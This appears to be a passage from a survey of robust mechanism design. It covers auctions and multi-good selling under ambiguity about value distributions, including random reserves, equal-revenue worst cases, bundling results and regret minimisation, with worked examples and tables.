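In *Correlation-robust auction design*, He and Li (2022) give the seller more information. She knows the marginal distribution of each bidder's value but not how the values are related. They show that, under some conditions on the marginal, a second-price auction with a random reserve is best among dominant-strategy mechanisms that sell only to the highest bidder. In *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions*, Zhang (2021) has a similar result that also allows for a group of bidders at the top value. For two bidders, under somewhat different conditions that include a large enough group at the top, he proves that this auction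 is best among all dominant-strategy mechanisms.

With two bidders, if the seller draws the reserve uniformly from 0 to 1, the average payment given values $v_1$ and $v_2$ is $(v_1^2+v_2^2)/2$. Each term involves only one bidder's value, so expected revenue depends on the marginals and not on how the values are correlated. With uniform marginals on $[0,1]$, expected revenue is 1/3.

The seller can do better by drawing the reserve uniformly between 0 and some $s$ below 1. Let $h(v)=\frac{\min(v,s)^2}{2s}$. Averaged over the reserve, the payment is at least $h(v_1)+h(v_2)$, with equality unless both values are above $s$. For uniform marginals, the expected value of this bound is $s-\frac23s^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.375 at $s=\frac34$. With $n$ bidders, the reserve in Zhang's auction is at most $r$ with probability $(r/s)^{1/(n-1)}$. For uniform marginals, the best $s$ is $1-\frac1{2n}$,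 and the guarantee is $\frac12-\frac1{4n}$.

Bachrach, Chen and colleagues consider a seller who knows the average of the highest value instead of each bidder's mean. All bidders but one may then have a value of zero, so she faces the one-buyer problem again. If she knows the average of the second-highest value, she should run a second-price auction with no reserve, which earns that average. For two independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. She can guarantee 0.305 if she knows the first average and 0.333 if she knows the second. No mechanism that lets bidders opt out without paying can guarantee more in either case.

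### Guarantees for the running example

In the table, every bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and has mean 1/2. In the first three revenue columns, the seller knows only this. In the fourth, she also knows that each value is uniformly distributed, and in the last, she knows that the values are uniform and independent, as in Myerson's model.

| Bidders | No reserve | Best deterministic auction | Random reserve | Random reserve, uniform marginals known | Uniform and independent |
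|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.318 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.377 | 0.417 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.438 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.464 | 0.475 | 0.818 |

Randomising adds most to the guarantee with two bidders (0.146). With ten it adds only 0.020, and a seller could reasonably skip both the lottery and the reserve. Learning the marginals also adds little with ten bidders, about 0.01, but learning that the values are independent as well adds another 0.34.

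## Auctions when bidders' values are independent

In the last section, nature could choose how the bidders' values depended on each other. Here the values are independent draws from one distribution, and nature chooses only that distribution.

Independence rules out linear programming because nature can't freely blend two markets. Suppose two bidders enter a second-price auction without a reserve. If both always value the object at 0.5, the auction earns 0.5. If each value is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, it earns 0.25. If nature could correlate values, it could toss a coin between these two markets, and the seller would earn the average, 0.375. The values would then be correlated because a value of 0.5 for one bidder would imply the same value for the other. Under independence, nature can only blend each bidder's distribution separately, so that each value is 0.5 with probability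 1/2, and 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The auction then earns 0.3125. Revenue is no longer a weighted sum of nature's probabilities, and the maxmin rule loses its justification from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which requires a convex set of priors.

### Two bidders and a known mean

Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen studied a seller who knows the mean $m$ of each bidder's value and that no value exceeds 1. They found that, for two bidders, the best mechanism of any kind is a second-price auction with a random reserve.

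Nature's distribution is the equal-revenue distribution from the one-buyer problem, now drawn separately for each bidder. Its lowest value $a$, which is also the probability of a value of 1, solves $a(1-\ln a)=m$. Virtual values are zero below 1, so, as in the last section, no mechanism earns more than the probability that at least one bidder has a value of 1. With $n$ bidders, this is

$$1-(1-a)^n .$$

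For two bidders in the running example, $a$ is 0.187 and the limit is 0.339.

It remains to find an auction that reaches this limit under every distribution with the right mean. Let $H(r)$ be the probability that the reserve is at most $r$. The seller collects the reserve if at least one value is above it, plus any amount by which the second-highest value exceeds it. Adding this up over all reserves gives

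$$\int_0^1\Big[v\,H'(v)\big(1-F(v)^2\big)+H(v)\big(1-F(v)\big)^2\Big]dv .$$

Nature wants this to be small, but it has to satisfy $\int_0^1(1-F(v))\,dv=m$. Subtract $\lambda(1-F(v))$ inside the integral, for some constant $\lambda$. This lowers the total by $\lambda m$ for every distribution nature may use, so it doesn't change which one is worst. Nature can now treat each $v$ as a separate problem, in which it chooses a single number $y=F(v)$ to minimise

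$$vH'(v)(1-y^2)+H(v)(1-y)^2-\lambda(1-y).$$

The method is called pointwise minimisation. The seller chooses $H$ so that the answer is always $y=1-a/v$, the equal-revenue distribution. Setting the slope to zero at that point gives

$$(v-a)H'(v)+\frac av H(v)=\frac\lambda2,$$

and the solution with $H(1)=1$ is

$$H(v)=\frac{1-a}{\ln(1/a)}\cdot\frac{v}{v-a}\,\ln\frac va\qquad\text{for }a<v\le1 .$$

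The expression in $y$ is a parabola that opens upwards, so this is its minimum. As $v$ falls towards $a$, $H$ tends to $(1-a)/\ln(1/a)$, and the seller puts that much probability on a reserve of zero. For $v$ below $a$, nature's best choice is then $y=0$, which again agrees with the equal-revenue distribution. Every other distribution with mean $m$ therefore earns the seller at least as much. Against the equal-revenue distribution, a reserve of $r\ge a$ earns

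$$r\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac ar\big)^2\Big)+a^2\Big(\tfrac1r-1\Big)=2a-a^2,$$

whatever $r$ is, and a reserve of zero earns the same. This equals $1-(1-a)^2$, so the auction reaches the limit.

In the running example, the seller sets no reserve 48% of the time and otherwise draws one at random between 0.187 and 1. Her guarantee is 0.339, compared with 0.318 for Che's auction when values may be correlated. Independence adds only 0.02 because the random reserve already protects her when competition is weak. Without a reserve, independence raises the guarantee from 0 to 0.25. If values are uniform, this auction earns 0.343, almost the same as Che's.

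Nature has only one best reply here, whereas it had many to Che's auction. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen attribute this to the revenue formula. Revenue is linear in the seller's probabilities, so nature can make her indifferent between reserves. But it is quadratic in $F$, so she usually can't make nature indifferent between distributions.

### Three or more bidders

With $n$ bidders, nature's problem at each $v$ is to minimise

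$$vH'(v)(1-y^n)+H(v)\big(1-ny^{n-1}+(n-1)y^n\big)-\lambda(1-y).$$

For three or more bidders, the first two terms are flat near $y=0$ while the last one rises, so zero is always a local minimum. Nature may choose it over the minimum at a larger $y$. As $v$ increases, nature switches from one minimum to the other, which leaves a gap in the distribution. In the running example with three bidders, nature's response to the best random reserve gives each bidder a value of 0.350 with probability 3/4. The remaining values follow an equal-revenue curve from 0.700 to 1, so none lie between 0.350 and 0.700.

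A seller who knows the distribution of values can earn more with a different kind of mechanism than with a second-price auction. In an example from Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen, there are three bidders whose values have a mean of 2/3. The best second-price auction has no reserve and guarantees revenue of 0.625. Under the worst distribution for this auction, each value is 5/9 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. A seller who knew this could treat all bids from 5/9 up to but not including 1 as ties and pick the winner at random. A lone bidder with a value of 1 would win only a third of the time if she bid less, so the seller could charge her 23/27 instead of the 5/9 she would pay in the second-price auction. This mechanism earns 0.75 under the same distribution.

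That distribution is nature's only best reply to the auction, so no second-price auction with a reserve can be part of a saddle point. To conclude that the auction is not optimal, we would also need to know that a saddle point exists, and the best mechanism for three or more bidders was still an open question in the paper. The possible loss is small, though. For three bidders in the running example, the best random reserve guarantees 0.439, and the equal-revenue distribution gives an upper limit of 0.462.

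### Fixed reserves

With three bidders, the seller sets no reserve 98% of the time, and with four or more she never sets one. Suzdaltsev (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Pricing in Independent Private Value Auctions*, had already shown that with two or more bidders, no fixed reserve does better than one equal to the seller's own value for the object, which is zero in the running example. With one buyer, she has to charge more than her own value.

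In his proof, he first finds the worst distribution for a reserve of zero by pointwise minimisation. At every $v$ below 1, nature's best choice of $F(v)$ is either zero or one fixed number, so each value takes only two levels. With three bidders in the running example, each value is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise, and the auction earns 7/16. Then, for every other reserve, he gives what he calls a threat distribution, which need not be the worst one but must keep the seller's revenue from exceeding what she could have guaranteed without a reserve. Against a reserve of 0.3, for example, nature can put 71% of the probability just under 0.3 and the rest at 1, and the auction then earns only 0.329.

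The table gives guarantees for the running example. The fourth column shows the lower of the equal-revenue limit and the mean, since nature can always give every bidder a value of exactly 0.5.

| Bidders | Best fixed reserve (zero) | Best random reserve | Limit for any mechanism | Random reserve, correlated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
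| 4 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.500 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.464 |

With ten bidders, the plain second-price auction's guarantee is already within 1% of the limit. Suzdaltsev contrasts this with Segal's 2003 result that a seller facing many independent bidders can estimate the distribution of values from their reports and earn nearly as much as if she had known it. Segal's approach earns much more than the plain auction in some markets, but its guarantee can't be much better, because no auction can earn more than 0.5 when every bidder's value is 0.5.

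Setting the reserve too low is also safer than setting it too high. With three bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the best reserve is 0.5, which gives an expected revenue of 0.531. Having no reserve gives 0.5, while a reserve of 0.9 gives 0.245. Suzdaltsev offers this asymmetry as another possible reason why sellers set low reserves in practice.

The same conclusion holds if the seller knows the mean and an upper limit on the variance but not the highest possible value. For two bidders with the mean and variance of the uniform distribution, the plain auction guarantees 1/3, and the uniform distribution is the worst case. The price is the lower of the two values, which equals their average minus half the gap between them, and no distribution with that variance has a larger average gap than the uniform. With one buyer and the same two moments, the seller could guarantee at most 0.190,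 compared with the 0.25 she could earn if she knew the distribution was uniform.

### Knowing the average highest or second-highest value

In October 2026, Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen, with Chen, Yang and Zhang, released a paper that supersedes their own and two other manuscripts from 2022. One of these, Zhang's *Information-Robust Optimal Auctions* (2022), proved that a random reserve is optimal for two bidders and left larger numbers open. The new paper still uses the second-price auction with a random reserve, the equal-revenue distribution and pointwise minimisation. It omits the case of a known individual mean, so the result for that case still depends on the 2022 paper and the short proof above. Instead, it assumes the seller knows the average of the highest value, $\mu$, or of the second-highest, $\eta$. In a second-price auction without a reserve, these are the average winning bid and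 the average price.

If the seller knows $\mu$, nature's constraint is $\int_0^1(1-F(v)^n)\,dv=\mu$, and the last term in its problem becomes $-\lambda(1-y^n)$. The slope in $y$ is then

$$n\,y^{n-2}\Big\{\big[(n-1)H(v)-vH'(v)+\lambda\big]y-(n-1)H(v)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is a straight line in $y$, so there is only one minimum, however many bidders there are. The seller places it at $y=1-a/v$ by solving

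$$vH'(v)+\frac{(n-1)a}{v-a}H(v)=\lambda .$$

At that solution, the slope is negative for smaller $y$ and positive for larger $y$. The auction therefore guarantees $1-(1-a)^n$, where $a$ now comes from the equation for $\mu$. The upper limit has the same form as before, so Bachrach and colleagues obtain an optimal mechanism for any number of bidders, which the analysis with a known mean did not give.

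For two bidders and $\mu=0.5$, $a$ is about 0.111 and the guarantee is 0.2095. Without a reserve, the guarantee is 0.0858. In the worst case for the auction without a reserve, each value is 0 with probability 71% and 1 otherwise, so both values are 1 only 8.6% of the time. If values could be correlated, the best guarantee would be 0.187.

This seller always sets a reserve of at least $a$, whereas the seller who knew the mean often set none. If she sometimes left the reserve at zero, nature could give each bidder a small chance of a zero value. That barely changes the average highest value, because it matters only when everyone's value is zero, but it noticeably lowers the second-highest value.

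If the seller knows $\eta$ instead, the plain second-price auction earns exactly $\eta$, just as it does with correlated values. No mechanism can guarantee more, because none earns more than $\eta$ when values follow the equal-revenue distribution with $1-(1-a)^n=\eta$. A positive reserve strictly lowers the guarantee. If the reserve can exceed $\eta$, nature gives every bidder a value of $\eta$, and some sales fail. If it can't, nature sets each value either just under the highest possible reserve or at 1, with probabilities that keep the average second-highest value at $\eta$. The seller then loses more from failed sales than she gains from higher prices. The plain auction is also optimal if the seller knows the average of the third-highest value, or of any lower one.

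A seller who knows both averages can compare $\eta$ with the guarantee she would have if she knew only $\mu$. If $\eta$ is higher, competition is strong and she should run the plain auction. If it is lower, she should draw a reserve at random. For two bidders and $\mu=0.5$, the formulas give:

| Average second-highest value | Best mechanism | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | random reserve | 0.276 |
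| 0.15 | random reserve | 0.218 |
| 0.2095 | either | 0.2095 |
| 0.30 | no reserve | 0.300 |
| 0.40 | no reserve | 0.400 |

Less competition can therefore raise the revenue the seller can guarantee. If the highest value averages 0.5 and the second-highest only 0.10, many bidders must have a value of zero and a few must have high values, so the seller can set her reserve price for those few. The same happened with one buyer when the variance was large and values had a ceiling.

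### A reason to use dominant strategies

Because the two bounds are equal, the seller also has a reason to ignore what bidders believe about each other. Suppose nature moves first, everyone learns the distribution, and the seller runs the best Bayesian mechanism for it. As long as bidders can opt out at no cost, no mechanism can guarantee more than she earns this way. Bachrach and colleagues show that in each of their cases a dominant-strategy auction guarantees exactly this amount, so ignoring beliefs does not lower the revenue she can guarantee. The second-price format is thus a result of their analysis, whereas Che had to restrict the mechanisms he compared.

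Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, had given a different reason. Their seller is confident about the distribution of values, perhaps from past auctions, but knows nothing about the bidders' beliefs. A dominant-strategy auction earns her the same whatever the bidders believe. She could instead ask them for their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and make the outcome depend on the answers, but such a mechanism can do badly if the beliefs are not what she expected.

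Chung and Ely prove that, under a condition that extends Myerson's assumption of increasing virtual values, for every mechanism there are bidder beliefs under which it earns no more than the best dominant-strategy auction. A single distribution of beliefs is enough to show this for every mechanism, so a seller who expected that distribution would choose a dominant-strategy auction even without being cautious. Their 2004 working paper includes an example where the condition fails and no view about the bidders' beliefs would lead a seller to that choice.

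The two arguments protect against different mistakes. Chung and Ely's seller could still be wrong about the distribution of values. The seller who knows only $\mu$ or $\eta$ needs no condition on the distribution's shape, but she needs that average to be right.

### Learning from past prices

A seller with records of past auctions often knows more than an average. In an ascending auction, bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out, so the seller sees the price but not the most the winner would have paid. With enough sales, she can estimate the whole distribution of prices, though not the distribution of any one bidder's value. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, assume the seller has this information and that bidders' values are independent but may have different distributions.

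Let $G$ be the distribution of the second-highest value. A second-price auction with reserve $p$ earns on average

$$p\,P(\text{highest value}\ge p)+\int_p^\infty\big(1-G(v)\big)\,dv .$$

The seller knows the second term, so the worst case is when the highest value tends to be low. This happens when all bidders have the same value distribution. Suppose there are two bidders and the price has been 0 or 1 equally often. If one bidder's value is always 1 and the other's is 1 half the time, the item always sells at a reserve of 1. If both have the same distribution, each has a value of 1 with probability 71%, and the item sells 91% of the time. With more bidders the probability of a sale falls, but never below 81.3%, so a reserve of 1 guarantees expected revenue of at least 0.813, compared with 0.5 without a reserve.

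If the seller knew only that the price averages 0.5, a reserve of 1 would guarantee no revenue, since all the values could be 0.5. The record of past prices rules out that case. The gain from a reserve is smaller when past prices were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A reserve of about 0.52 then guarantees revenue of 0.532 for any number of bidders, while selling without a reserve earns 0.5.

The seller can therefore choose her reserve as if the bidders were identical. Tang and Wang prove that this auction has the highest guarantee of any dominant-strategy mechanism if the virtual value for identical bidders never decreases with value above the reserve. Without that condition, the auction with the best reserve still achieves at least $2-\sqrt2$, or about 59%, of the highest possible guarantee.

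If the condition fails, the seller should not simply run Myerson's auction for identical bidders. Suppose three bidders each have a value of 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 otherwise. Myerson's auction, which breaks ties at random, earns 1.36. The same distribution of prices could come from two bidders who more often have a value of 2 and a third whose value is zero, in which case no mechanism earns more than 1.32. In Myerson's auction, a lone high bidder pays more if bidding low would have tied her with more rivals, and the seller cannot learn the number of rivals from the price records.

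The best mechanism depends on which value's distribution the seller knows. If she knows the distribution of the highest value, a posted price is optimal, because there may be only one serious bidder. If she knows the distribution of the lowest value, every bidder's value is at least that high, and Myerson's auction for identical bidders, with random tie-breaking, is optimal.

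## Selling several goods to one buyer

When a seller has one good and knows the distribution of the buyer's value, one fixed price is the best she can do. With two goods, her options include pricing each separately, selling them only as a bundle, and mixed bundling, which means selling them singly with a discount on the pair. In what follows, a buyer's value for several goods is the sum of the values for each.

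*Robust Multidimensional Screening* (Deb, 2026) compares these options for two goods whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Selling each good separately at 0.5 earns the seller 0.5 on average. Selling only the bundle, at 0.816, earns 0.544. The bundle sells with probability 2/3 because a high value for one good often makes up for a low value for the other. Mixed bundling, with each good priced at 0.667 and the pair at 0.862, earns 0.549, the most any mechanism can earn.

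### Why two goods are hard

A small change in the distribution of the buyer's values can change the form of the best menu. Suppose the buyer's values for two goods are both uniform between $\theta$ and $\theta+1$. If $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.077, the seller should offer one good for certain plus a chance of getting the other. If $\theta$ is higher, she should offer only the bundle. For some other distributions, the best menu consists of infinitely many lotteries. Deb knew of no solution for more than six independent uniform goods.

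With one good, a buyer with a higher value never pays less, which makes the theory manageable. With two goods, a buyer with higher values can pay less. Suppose a seller charges 0.20 for good 1, 0.45 for good 2 and 1.00 for both, and allows each buyer only one purchase. A buyer with values of 0.20 and 0.60 takes good 2 and pays 0.45. A buyer with values of 0.50 and 0.60 takes good 1 and pays 0.20. Hart and Reny showed in 2015 that even the highest revenue a seller can earn may fall when buyers' values rise. Hart and Nisan found distributions for which selling the goods separately and selling them as a bundle each earn only a negligible share of that highest revenue.

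### Known distributions, unknown correlation

To find such a menu, the seller needs the joint distribution of the values. Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, assumed that she knows the distribution of each good's value but nothing about how the values are related. He proved that she maximizes her worst-case revenue by selling each good separately, at the price she would charge if it were her only good.

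Selling the goods separately earns the same revenue whatever the correlation between their values, because the revenue from each good depends only on that good's distribution. For two uniform goods it earns 0.5. A fixed price $p$ for the bundle guarantees at most 0.25. If $p$ is at most 1, the values can be correlated so that they add up to just under $p$ whenever the first is below $p$. The bundle then sells with probability $1-p$, so its expected revenue is at most $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25. If $p$ is above 1, the values can be correlated so that they always add up to 1, and the bundle never sells.

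Carroll points out that this comparison doesn't rule out a menu whose revenue varies with the correlation but always exceeds 0.5. Ruling that out requires a single joint distribution under which no mechanism earns more than separate sale. Deb gives a short proof that such a distribution exists when each good's virtual value increases with the buyer's value for it.

Let the two values always rise together, so that a buyer at the 30th percentile for one good is also at the 30th percentile for the other. Let $z$ be the buyer's rank, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $v_1(z)$ and $v_2(z)$ be the values at that rank. Take any mechanism, and let $q_i(z)$ be the chance that a buyer of rank $z$ gets good $i$. Let $U(z)$ be that buyer's gain after paying. Since a buyer could report a slightly different rank, honesty requires

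$$U'(z)=v_1'(z)\,q_1(z)+v_2'(z)\,q_2(z).$$

The seller collects the value of what she hands over, minus the buyer's gain. On average this is at most

$$\int_0^1\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[v_i(z)-(1-z)\,v_i'(z)\Big]q_i(z)\,dz .$$

The slope $v_i'(z)$ is one divided by the density of good $i$'s value, so the bracket is Myerson's virtual value for good $i$. No term in the sum links the goods, so the seller maximises it by selling each good exactly when its virtual value is positive, as separate monopoly prices do.

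If virtual values don't always increase with value, values for the two goods that rise together may not be the worst case for the seller. Suppose the buyer's values are equally likely to be 0.20 and 0, 0.25 and 0.50, or 0.55 and 0.80. The best separate prices, 0.20 and 0.50, earn 0.533, and the odd menu described above earns 0.55 if an indifferent buyer chooses the more expensive option. If the pairs are instead 0.20 and 0.80, 0.25 and 0.50, and 0.55 and 0, the same menu earns only 0.367, while the separate prices still earn 0.533.

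For the general case, Carroll extends virtual values to any problem of this kind and looks for a joint distribution under which the virtual value of a combination of goods is the sum of the goods' own virtual values. This requirement is a system of linear equations, which he solves using the long-run distribution of a random process. He concedes that the solution has a mathematical interpretation but perhaps no economic one. His proof does not restrict preferences within each component, so it also covers, for example, a seller who offers each product in several qualities.

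### Moments for groups of goods

Carroll's seller knows a great deal about each good and nothing about their relation. Yeon-Koo Che and Weijie Zhong studied other combinations of knowledge in *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*. (This is a different Che from the one who worked on auctions with correlated bidders.)

One model divides the goods into groups. The seller knows the mean of each good's value and one measure of spread for each group's total value. That measure can be the variance, the average of some other convex function, or an upper limit on the total. She doesn't know how the totals of different groups are related, or how a group's total is divided among its goods.

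Che and Zhong prove that the seller should sell each group of goods as a bundle, at its own random price. This means selling the goods separately if each is its own group, selling them all as a single bundle if they form one group, and selling partial bundles otherwise.

To describe the worst distribution, let $m_i$ be the mean for good $i$ and $m_K$ the sum of the means in group $K$. Nature draws a single number $X$ that is at least $x$ with probability $1/x$, and sets

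$$S_K=\min(\alpha_K X,\ \beta_K),\qquad v_i=\frac{m_i}{m_K}\,S_K .$$

Here $S_K$ is the total value of group $K$, so every total follows an equal-revenue distribution and all the values rise together. If the total has a known upper limit, $\beta_K$ is that limit and $\alpha_K$ solves $\alpha_K(1+\ln(\beta_K/\alpha_K))=m_K$, the same equation as for one good. The seller's guarantee is the sum of the $\alpha_K$.

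Both halves of the saddle point follow from the one-good case. Under this distribution, the virtual value of every good is zero until its group's total reaches $\beta_K$, which happens with probability $\alpha_K/\beta_K$, so no mechanism can earn more than $\alpha_K$ from group $K$. For the other half, the dual certificate for one good also works for each group's total.

### Two goods, four states of knowledge

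Suppose good 1 has a mean of 0.6 and good 2 a mean of 0.2. The table gives the best guarantee from separate random prices and from a random price for the bundle.

| What the seller knows | Separate sale | One bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Each mean, and that each value is at most 1 | 0.303 | 0.265 |
| The mean of the total (0.8), and that each value is at most 1 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Each mean, and that the total is at most 2 | below 0.265 | 0.265 |
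| The mean of the total (0.8), and that the total is at most 2 | 0.204 | 0.265 |

The bundle column is the same in every row because the buyer's total value always has a mean of 0.8 and a maximum of 2, and the worst distribution of that total is always feasible.

In the first row, selling the goods separately lets the seller use what she knows about each one, and her guarantee is $0.252+0.050$ before rounding. In the last row, she knows only about the total value, so Nature can put all of it into one good or spread it over both. Separate prices high enough to earn much from a buyer who values only one good lose sales when the value is spread over both, while the bundle earns the same in either case.

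The middle rows show that the limit on values matters more than the means. If the seller knows each mean but knows a limit only for the total, she should still sell a bundle. If she knows a limit for each good but only the mean of the total, the two methods tie, because both goods then have a mean of 0.4 in the worst case. Two identical goods always produce a tie of this kind.

### What threatens the wrong bundle

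Suppose the seller has three goods. Good 1 has a mean value of 0.6 and is worth at most 1. Goods 2 and 3 each have a mean value of 0.25, and together they are worth at most 1. The seller should price good 1 separately and sell goods 2 and 3 as a pair, which guarantees expected revenue of $0.252+0.187=0.439$.

Other formats would do just as well against the worst distribution, so Che and Zhong look for other distributions under which those formats earn less. Under the worst distribution, 18.7% of buyers value goods 2 and 3 at 0.5 each. If a few of these buyers instead value one of the two goods at 1 and the other at 0, a seller of the pair loses nothing, because the total is still 1, but a seller with separate prices loses one of her two sales to each of them.

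If the seller bundles all three goods, a high price turns away buyers who would have paid the maximum for good 1 but value goods 2 and 3 at less than their maximum. Nature exploits this by making low total values of goods 2 and 3 lower and high ones higher.

Adams and Yellen argued in 1976 that bundling is profitable when values are negatively correlated. In Che and Zhong's worst case the values are positively correlated, but the seller bundles because the values could be negatively correlated. Learning that they are at least slightly positively correlated wouldn't help her, because the worst distribution already satisfies that condition.

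The seller should bundle goods when her information is about their total value, and sell them separately when she knows nothing about how their values are related. Che and Zhong prove this for a much wider class of ambiguity sets. The seller may know anything about the distribution of each group's total value, but she knows nothing about how the totals are related or how each total is divided among the group's goods, except for the mean value of each good. Carroll's result for ordinary goods is the case in which every group contains one good.

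### Regret and separate sale

Koçyiğit, Rujeerapaiboon and Kuhn (2022), in *Robust Multidimensional Pricing*, found that selling the goods separately is also best for a seller who knows a range for each good's value and wants to minimise regret. Che and Zhong mention this result as a parallel to their own.

Suppose a buyer values each of two goods between 0 and 1, and define regret as the buyer's total value minus the revenue. The seller can sell the goods separately, drawing each price with density $1/p$ between $1/e$ and 1. A buyer who values a good at $v \ge 1/e$ then pays $v-1/e$ for it on average, so the regret on that good is $1/e$. For lower values the regret is $v$, which is smaller. The total regret is therefore at most $2/e$, or about 0.74. No mechanism can guarantee less, because if both goods have the same value, drawn from the equal-revenue distribution between $1/e$ and 1, the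 total value averages $4/e$ and no mechanism earns more than $2/e$ on average.

If the seller also knows the two means, the average total value is fixed, so minimising regret is the same as maximising guaranteed revenue. Selling the goods separately is then best, for the reason given in the first row of the table.

### When the buyer is still learning

In *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, Deb and Roesler study a seller who knows the joint distribution of the goods' values but not how much the buyer will learn about them before deciding. They show that she should sell the goods as a single bundle if swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

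Like Carroll's seller, this seller knows each good's distribution, but she also knows the distribution of the total, so the rule need not favor separate sale. As with one good, the buyer's estimates can't vary more than the true values do, which limits the spread of each estimate and of their total. When variations in the goods' values partly cancel out, the limit on the total is tighter. For two independent goods with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a random bundle price guarantees 0.482, compared with 0.407 for separate random prices.

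Che and Zhong show that the goods need not be interchangeable, as long as each good is expected to make up the same share of any given total. They also show that a seller who knows the joint distribution within each group of goods but not across groups should sell one bundle per group. Their example is an investment bank that understands how assets within each sector move together but not how the sectors are related. If the returns fit a standard model of asset prices, the bank should offer one index fund per sector.

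### Independent goods

So far, nature has chosen how the values of different goods or groups are related, unless the seller knew the relationship. If the seller knows that the values are independent, the answer can change completely.

Suppose a seller has 100 goods, and each value has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. If the values may be correlated, she can guarantee only 0.190 per good, because the buyer might value every good the same. The total value would then have a standard deviation of about 29. If the values are independent, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total is only 2.9 around a mean of 50. The fixed-price formula for a known mean and variance then gives a bundle price of 41.5 and a guarantee of 37.2, or 0.372 per good. With independent values, the guarantee per good approaches the mean of 0.5 as the number of goods grows.

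This fits the rule, because a seller who knows the goods' values are independent can infer a lot about their total. Independence also makes the ambiguity set nonconvex, so the saddle-point proofs above don't apply.

In *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance*, van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden study a seller who knows the mean $\mu$ and the MAD $d$ of each value. The variance may now be infinite, and the bundle no longer earns the full mean. Van Eck and colleagues prove that as the number of goods grows, no mechanism can guarantee more than

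$$\mu-\frac d2$$

per good, and that one fixed price for the whole bundle reaches this limit. With a mean of 0.5 and a MAD of 0.25, the limit is 0.375 per good. If the values could be correlated, the best guarantee would be 0.191.

The missing $d/2$ comes from rare, enormous values. Nature can set each good's value just below 0.375 almost always and make it huge so rarely that even a large collection hardly ever contains such a good. These rare values add 0.125 to the mean, but a bundle priced above 0.375 per good almost never sells. A price aimed only at the rare values earns about 0.125 per good. If $d$ is greater than $\mu$, such a price would earn more than the low bundle price, so nature spreads the rare values over several levels of very different size, and no single price can profit from more than a small part of them.

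Van Eck and colleagues show that the bundle earns the limit by ignoring all values above a high cutoff. This removes little more than $d/2$ from the mean of each good. The remaining values have a finite variance, so their total is very likely to be close to its mean or above it, and the seller sets her price a little below that mean.

The bundle is optimal among all mechanisms, including random ones, but only in revenue per good and only as the number of goods tends to infinity. It is not optimal with a single good, where a fixed price guarantees 0.125 and a random one 0.191. In this example, the probability bound in the proof shows that the bundle beats separate random prices once there are about 13,000 goods. The bound is crude and far fewer goods may be enough, but van Eck and colleagues leave the speed of convergence open. They also prove that the same bundle price has the lowest regret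 and the highest competitive ratio in the limit, but only among fixed bundle prices.

A streaming service with a huge catalogue comes closest to this model if its customers' tastes for different titles are nearly independent. But a customer who likes one crime series probably likes others, and this correlation makes the customer's total value for the catalogue harder to predict.

Mixed bundling, which means selling goods singly and also discounting combinations, doesn't fit the rule, although many shops use it. It is the best choice for a seller who knows that the buyer's values for two goods are independent and uniform, but Che and Zhong know of no ambiguity set that would lead a cautious seller to choose it.

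## Regret, revenue share and ties between optimal mechanisms

The best random price in the running example guarantees the seller 0.187. If every buyer values the good at 0.5, she earns only 0.187, whereas a seller who knew the market would charge 0.5 and earn 0.5. Maxmin ignores this loss of 0.313 because it depends only on what the seller earns in her worst market. For a seller who cares about such losses, the usual alternatives are to minimize regret or maximize the competitive ratio.

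### Regret when only the highest value is known

For a seller who knows only that values lie between 0 and 1, maxmin ranks all mechanisms equally. *Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) instead has the seller minimise her maximum regret, where regret is the buyer's value minus what the seller collects.

With a fixed price $p$, regret is almost $p$ if the value is just below the price and $1-p$ if the value is 1. The best fixed price is therefore 0.5, with a worst-case regret of 0.5. A random price does better if regret is the same, $\delta$, for every buyer who might buy. Such a buyer must pay $v-\delta$ on average, and since the average payment rises at the rate $v\,g(v)$, the price needs density $g(v)=1/v$ from $\delta$ to 1. The total probability, $\ln(1/\delta)$, must be 1, so $\delta=1/e$, or about 0.368. The seller of two goods used this same random price for each good.

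No mechanism has a lower maximum regret, because nature can again reply with the equal-revenue distribution between $1/e$ and 1.

A seller who knew that distribution would earn only $1/e$, the same as the random price, so the random price has no regret against her in that market. The answer is still the same under that benchmark, because *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) has nature pick at random among markets in which all buyers have the same value, and a seller who knows the distribution in such a market knows the value.

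The regret-minimising price does not guarantee any revenue, because it is never below 0.368 and every buyer may have a value lower than that. If values are uniform, it earns 0.200, slightly more than the 0.197 earned by the maxmin random price, which uses the mean.

A known lowest value $a$ changes the answer only if $a$ is above $1/e$. The smallest possible regret is then $a\ln(1/a)$, according to *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023). If values lie between 0.5 and 1, for example, the seller charges 0.5 with probability 31% and otherwise draws a higher price with density $1/p$. Her regret is at most 0.347. A maxmin seller would always charge 0.5, and her regret could be as high as 0.5.

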